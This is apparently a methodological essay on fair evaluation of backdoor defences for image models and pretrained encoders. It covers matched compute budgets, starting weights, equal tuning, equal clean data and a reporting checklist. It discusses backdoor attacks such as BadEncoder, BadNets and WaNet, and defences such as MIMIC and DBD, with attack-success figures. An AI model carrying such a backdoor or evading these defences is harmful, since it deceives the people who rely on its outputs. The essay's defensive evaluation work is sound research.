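GPU time is the measure closest to what a user pays for, but it favours efficient code and methods that suit the tester's hardware. It can also depend on whether the model has a backdoor. Abad and colleagues found that some defences ran faster on clean models and others ran slower. Three of the defences they tested, including PDB, did not finish some runs within ten hours. A time limit like that is also a budget, and it excludes slow methods without showing how well they would have done.

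For a pipeline comparison, GPU time on the same hardware is the most useful unit to match. For a component comparison, an estimate of computation is better because it depends less on the implementation. In both cases, it makes sense to treat the budget as a ceiling, so that the undefended network may train for as long as the defence does but can stop earlier if that gives better validation accuracy. The timing of its learning-rate reductions must be adjusted to the training length, or the longer run may be no better annealed than the short one.

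The alternative is to shorten the defence until it fits the baseline's budget. This takes less compute, but it can handicap a method that needs long training. Comparing the methods at two or three budgets would show whether their ranking depends on the budget.

### Defences that cannot use the same start

Some methods cannot sensibly be run in every cell of the table. *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents MIMIC, which aims to remove a backdoor by training a new encoder to reproduce the suspect encoder's features on clean images. Training puts the most emphasis on the layers that share the most information with those features. The new encoder starts from random weights so that it inherits no backdoor. Other defences, such as fine-tuning and NAD, repair the suspect encoder itself, so giving MIMIC their starting weights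 would defeat its purpose.

Two matched comparisons are still possible. The first switches off MIMIC's protective parts but keeps its random initialisation. When Han and colleagues copied only the features, the attack succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the full method on the same road-sign task. Random initialisation alone therefore does not keep the backdoor out.

The other comparison is with MEDIC, an earlier defence that also copies a model's behaviour into a randomly initialised network. The table gives averages over six pairs, each consisting of an encoder attacked with BadEncoder and a new task.

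| Method | Starting weights | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | backdoored encoder | 76.3 | 97.7 |
| Fine-tuning | backdoored encoder | 68.2 | 17.5 |
| MEDIC | random | 65.8 | 14.0 |
| MIMIC | random | 76.8 | 8.1 |

The starting weights cannot explain MIMIC's 11-point lead in accuracy over MEDIC. They could explain part of its lead over fine-tuning.

MIMIC also appears to give slightly higher accuracy overall than no defence. The whole gain comes from recognising house numbers, where accuracy rises by about 7 points, while it falls by 2 to 4 points on the other tasks. Running MIMIC on a clean encoder would show whether the gain is related to removing a backdoor. Han and colleagues report such a test, but MIMIC's three accuracies in it are identical, to two decimal places, to those for the backdoored encoder. Separate training runs would hardly ever produce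 identical results, so one set of figures was probably copied from the other and the test can't serve as a control.

DBD has a similar difficulty with random weights, because its sorting step makes little sense if the frozen backbone has learned nothing. The tester should enter "cannot run" in that cell and give the reason. If a defence runs from a pretrained start but performs badly, the tester should first retune its thresholds, which its designers chose for a different start. If it still performs badly, the poor result counts.

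### The cost of the extra runs

The most informative control for DBD is an undefended network trained from DBD's SimCLR weights for the rest of DBD's budget. DBD and its baseline together take the equivalent of about 986 supervised epochs on CIFAR-10. Because the SimCLR weights already exist, this control would add only 386, or 39%. Training an undefended network from random weights for DBD's entire budget would add 786, or 80%. A team that can run only one of these controls should choose the first, which supplies the missing *Q*(∅, *s*₁, *b*₁).

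One dirty-label and one clean-label attack would be a reasonable minimum for the controls, because starting from pretrained weights may have opposite effects on the two.

This takes little compute compared with a broad survey. Abad and colleagues used the full annual computing allowance of two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer. Xu and colleagues needed 27 GPU-hours to extend their schedule comparison to eight defences.

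Clean controls can also be reused. Xu and colleagues tried a separately trained clean network with the same recipe instead of training a clean twin for every attack. For fine-tuning, NAD, fine-pruning and SAU, the average error in a single use was 0.1 to 0.7 points. For four less stable defences it was 1.6 to 6.8 points, so a reused control is useful for them only when averaging over several networks.

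### Equal tuning

The same problem arose earlier in research on semi-supervised learning. Researchers often keep only 4,000 of CIFAR-10's labels and compare ordinary training on those labelled images with a method that also uses the unlabelled ones. Published error rates for this baseline ranged from 13.6% to 34.9%. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) gave the baseline and every method the same network and 1,000 tuning trials each.

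One of these methods, the Π-model, trains a network to make consistent predictions for an image despite noise or distortion. An earlier paper reported that it cut the error from 34.85% to 12.36%, but Oliver and colleagues found a reduction from 20.26% to 16.37%. The gain shrank from 22.5 points to 3.9. The better baseline accounts for 14.6 of the 18.6 points lost, and the rest comes from the Π-model's higher error in the new set-up. Oliver and colleagues warn that this set-up is not directly comparable with earlier ones.

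They also asked for a transfer-learning baseline, which corresponds to the pretrained, undefended cell in the factorial design. They pretrained the same network on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on the 4,000 labelled images, with no tuning specific to this baseline. Its error was 12.09%, compared with 13.13% for the best semi-supervised method. When they removed the 252 ImageNet classes that resemble CIFAR-10's, the error rose to 12.91%. Pretraining on ImageNet gave no convincing results on house numbers, so the strength of this baseline depends on how similar the pretraining and target datasets are.

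In *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) compared semi-supervised methods with fine-tuning on the labelled images alone, starting from CLIP and DINOv2. Across 12 settings, fine-tuning often matched the semi-supervised methods, most of which were designed for random initial weights. Fine-tuning on labelled images alone may also match DBD's semi-supervised final stage, which begins from pretrained weights too.

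Backdoor researchers have handled equal tuning in different ways. Huang and colleagues ran a grid search for two of DBD's rivals, DPSGD and NAD, and left DBD at its defaults. For each attack, they looked for the settings that maximised clean accuracy minus attack success. This approach has three problems, although it seems to favour the rivals.

First, a new method's defaults have usually been tuned. DBD's include a different MixMatch loss weight and a different final-stage length for each dataset. Second, the search was coarse. The learning rates tried for NAD's fine-tuning stage were 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Under BadNets on CIFAR-10, 0.1 gave 33% clean accuracy and 0.001 left attack success at 100%, so any good value between 0.01 and 0.1 went untested. Third, the printed results do not always follow the stated rule. For NAD against WaNet on CIFAR-10, the rule favours a setting with 88.1% accuracy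 and 3.6% attack success, but the main table gives one with 91.8% and 9.5%. DBD had 91.2% and 0.4%, so it still leads whichever NAD setting is used.

Abad and colleagues used default settings, which they call the only fair and realistic option. Using defaults stops testers from favouring a method, but it rewards defences developed on similar data. With these settings, nearly every defence tested on full ImageNet either left the backdoor working or ruined clean accuracy. This is a reason to be cautious about using the defaults, though tuned versions might do better.

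If a tester tunes the defences, giving each one the same number of trials is a workable rule, although the trials will cover the options less thoroughly for a method with six settings than for a method with one. Picking the run with the lowest attack success on the test trigger, as BackdoorBench does for adversarial neuron pruning, uses information that a real defender lacks. The tester could instead tune every defence on one set of attacks and test it on others.

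Tuning on clean accuracy alone is realistic but noisy. Oliver and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far the error measured on *n* validation images can stray from the true error:

$$\Pr\big(|\bar V - \mathbb{E}[V]| < p\big) > 1 - 2\exp(-2np^2)$$

Measuring accuracy to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 images under a cautious bound. With 2,500 images, a typical size for a clean set in this field, the same bound gives a margin of 2.7 points. The usual normal approximation gives about one point at 93% accuracy, but many of the differences between defences are no larger than that. Testing all methods on the same images removes some of the noise, but Oliver and colleagues still could not reliably separate their methods on realistically small validation sets.

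### Equal clean data

Huang and colleagues gave clean images to Neural Cleanse and NAD but not to DBD. Han and colleagues gave MIMIC and seven competing methods the same 2,000 clean images, or 4% of the data. The second comparison is easier to interpret, but the same images are not always equally useful to every method. MIMIC can learn from unlabelled images, but Han and colleagues had to adapt the other methods, which were built for labelled data.

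A defence that needs no clean images, such as DBD, is harder to match with one that uses them. Testing DBD without these images reflects its main practical advantage. A component comparison could also give DBD the rival's clean images, which it could place in its trusted half with their labels. Running both versions would show how much of the rival's lead comes from the extra data.

If a defence uses clean images, the comparison should also include a simple baseline that discards the untrusted data and trains only on the clean set, so that no poisoned image can implant a backdoor. This baseline is weak when trained from random weights but can be strong when it starts from pretrained ones. Zhang, Mai and colleagues trained a single linear layer on frozen DINOv2 features with limited labelled data and reached 91.7% on CIFAR-10, close to the 92.4% that DBD reaches under BadNets. DINOv2 is much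 larger than DBD's ResNet-18, and the baseline is safe only if the encoder is clean. Still, a defence that starts from such an encoder and uses clean images should have to outperform this baseline.

### What to report

- **The source of the starting weights for every network, including the baseline.** Readers could otherwise credit the protective step with a gain from pretraining.
- **An undefended network with the defence's starting weights and budget.** This separates the cost of the defence from the benefit of its training.
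- **Epochs, gradient steps and GPU time for each stage.** A budget that looks equal in one unit may be several times larger in another.
- **The full learning-rate schedule.** An unfinished baseline can make further training look like a successful repair.
- **The number of settings tried for each method, and the rule for choosing among them.** This exposes uneven tuning and choices that depend on knowing the trigger.
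- **The number of clean images, whether they have labels, and the result of training on them alone.** A defence may otherwise get credit for what the clean data could do without it.
- **Clean accuracy and attack success in every cell, with the spread over seeds.** Differences alone can hide a failed attack, a surviving backdoor or a gap no larger than chance.
- **The defence's effect on a clean twin.** Without it, readers may mistake the ordinary effect of further training for the price of removing a backdoor.
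- **Any combination that could not run, and why.** An unexplained gap can pass for a failed defence, or conceal one.
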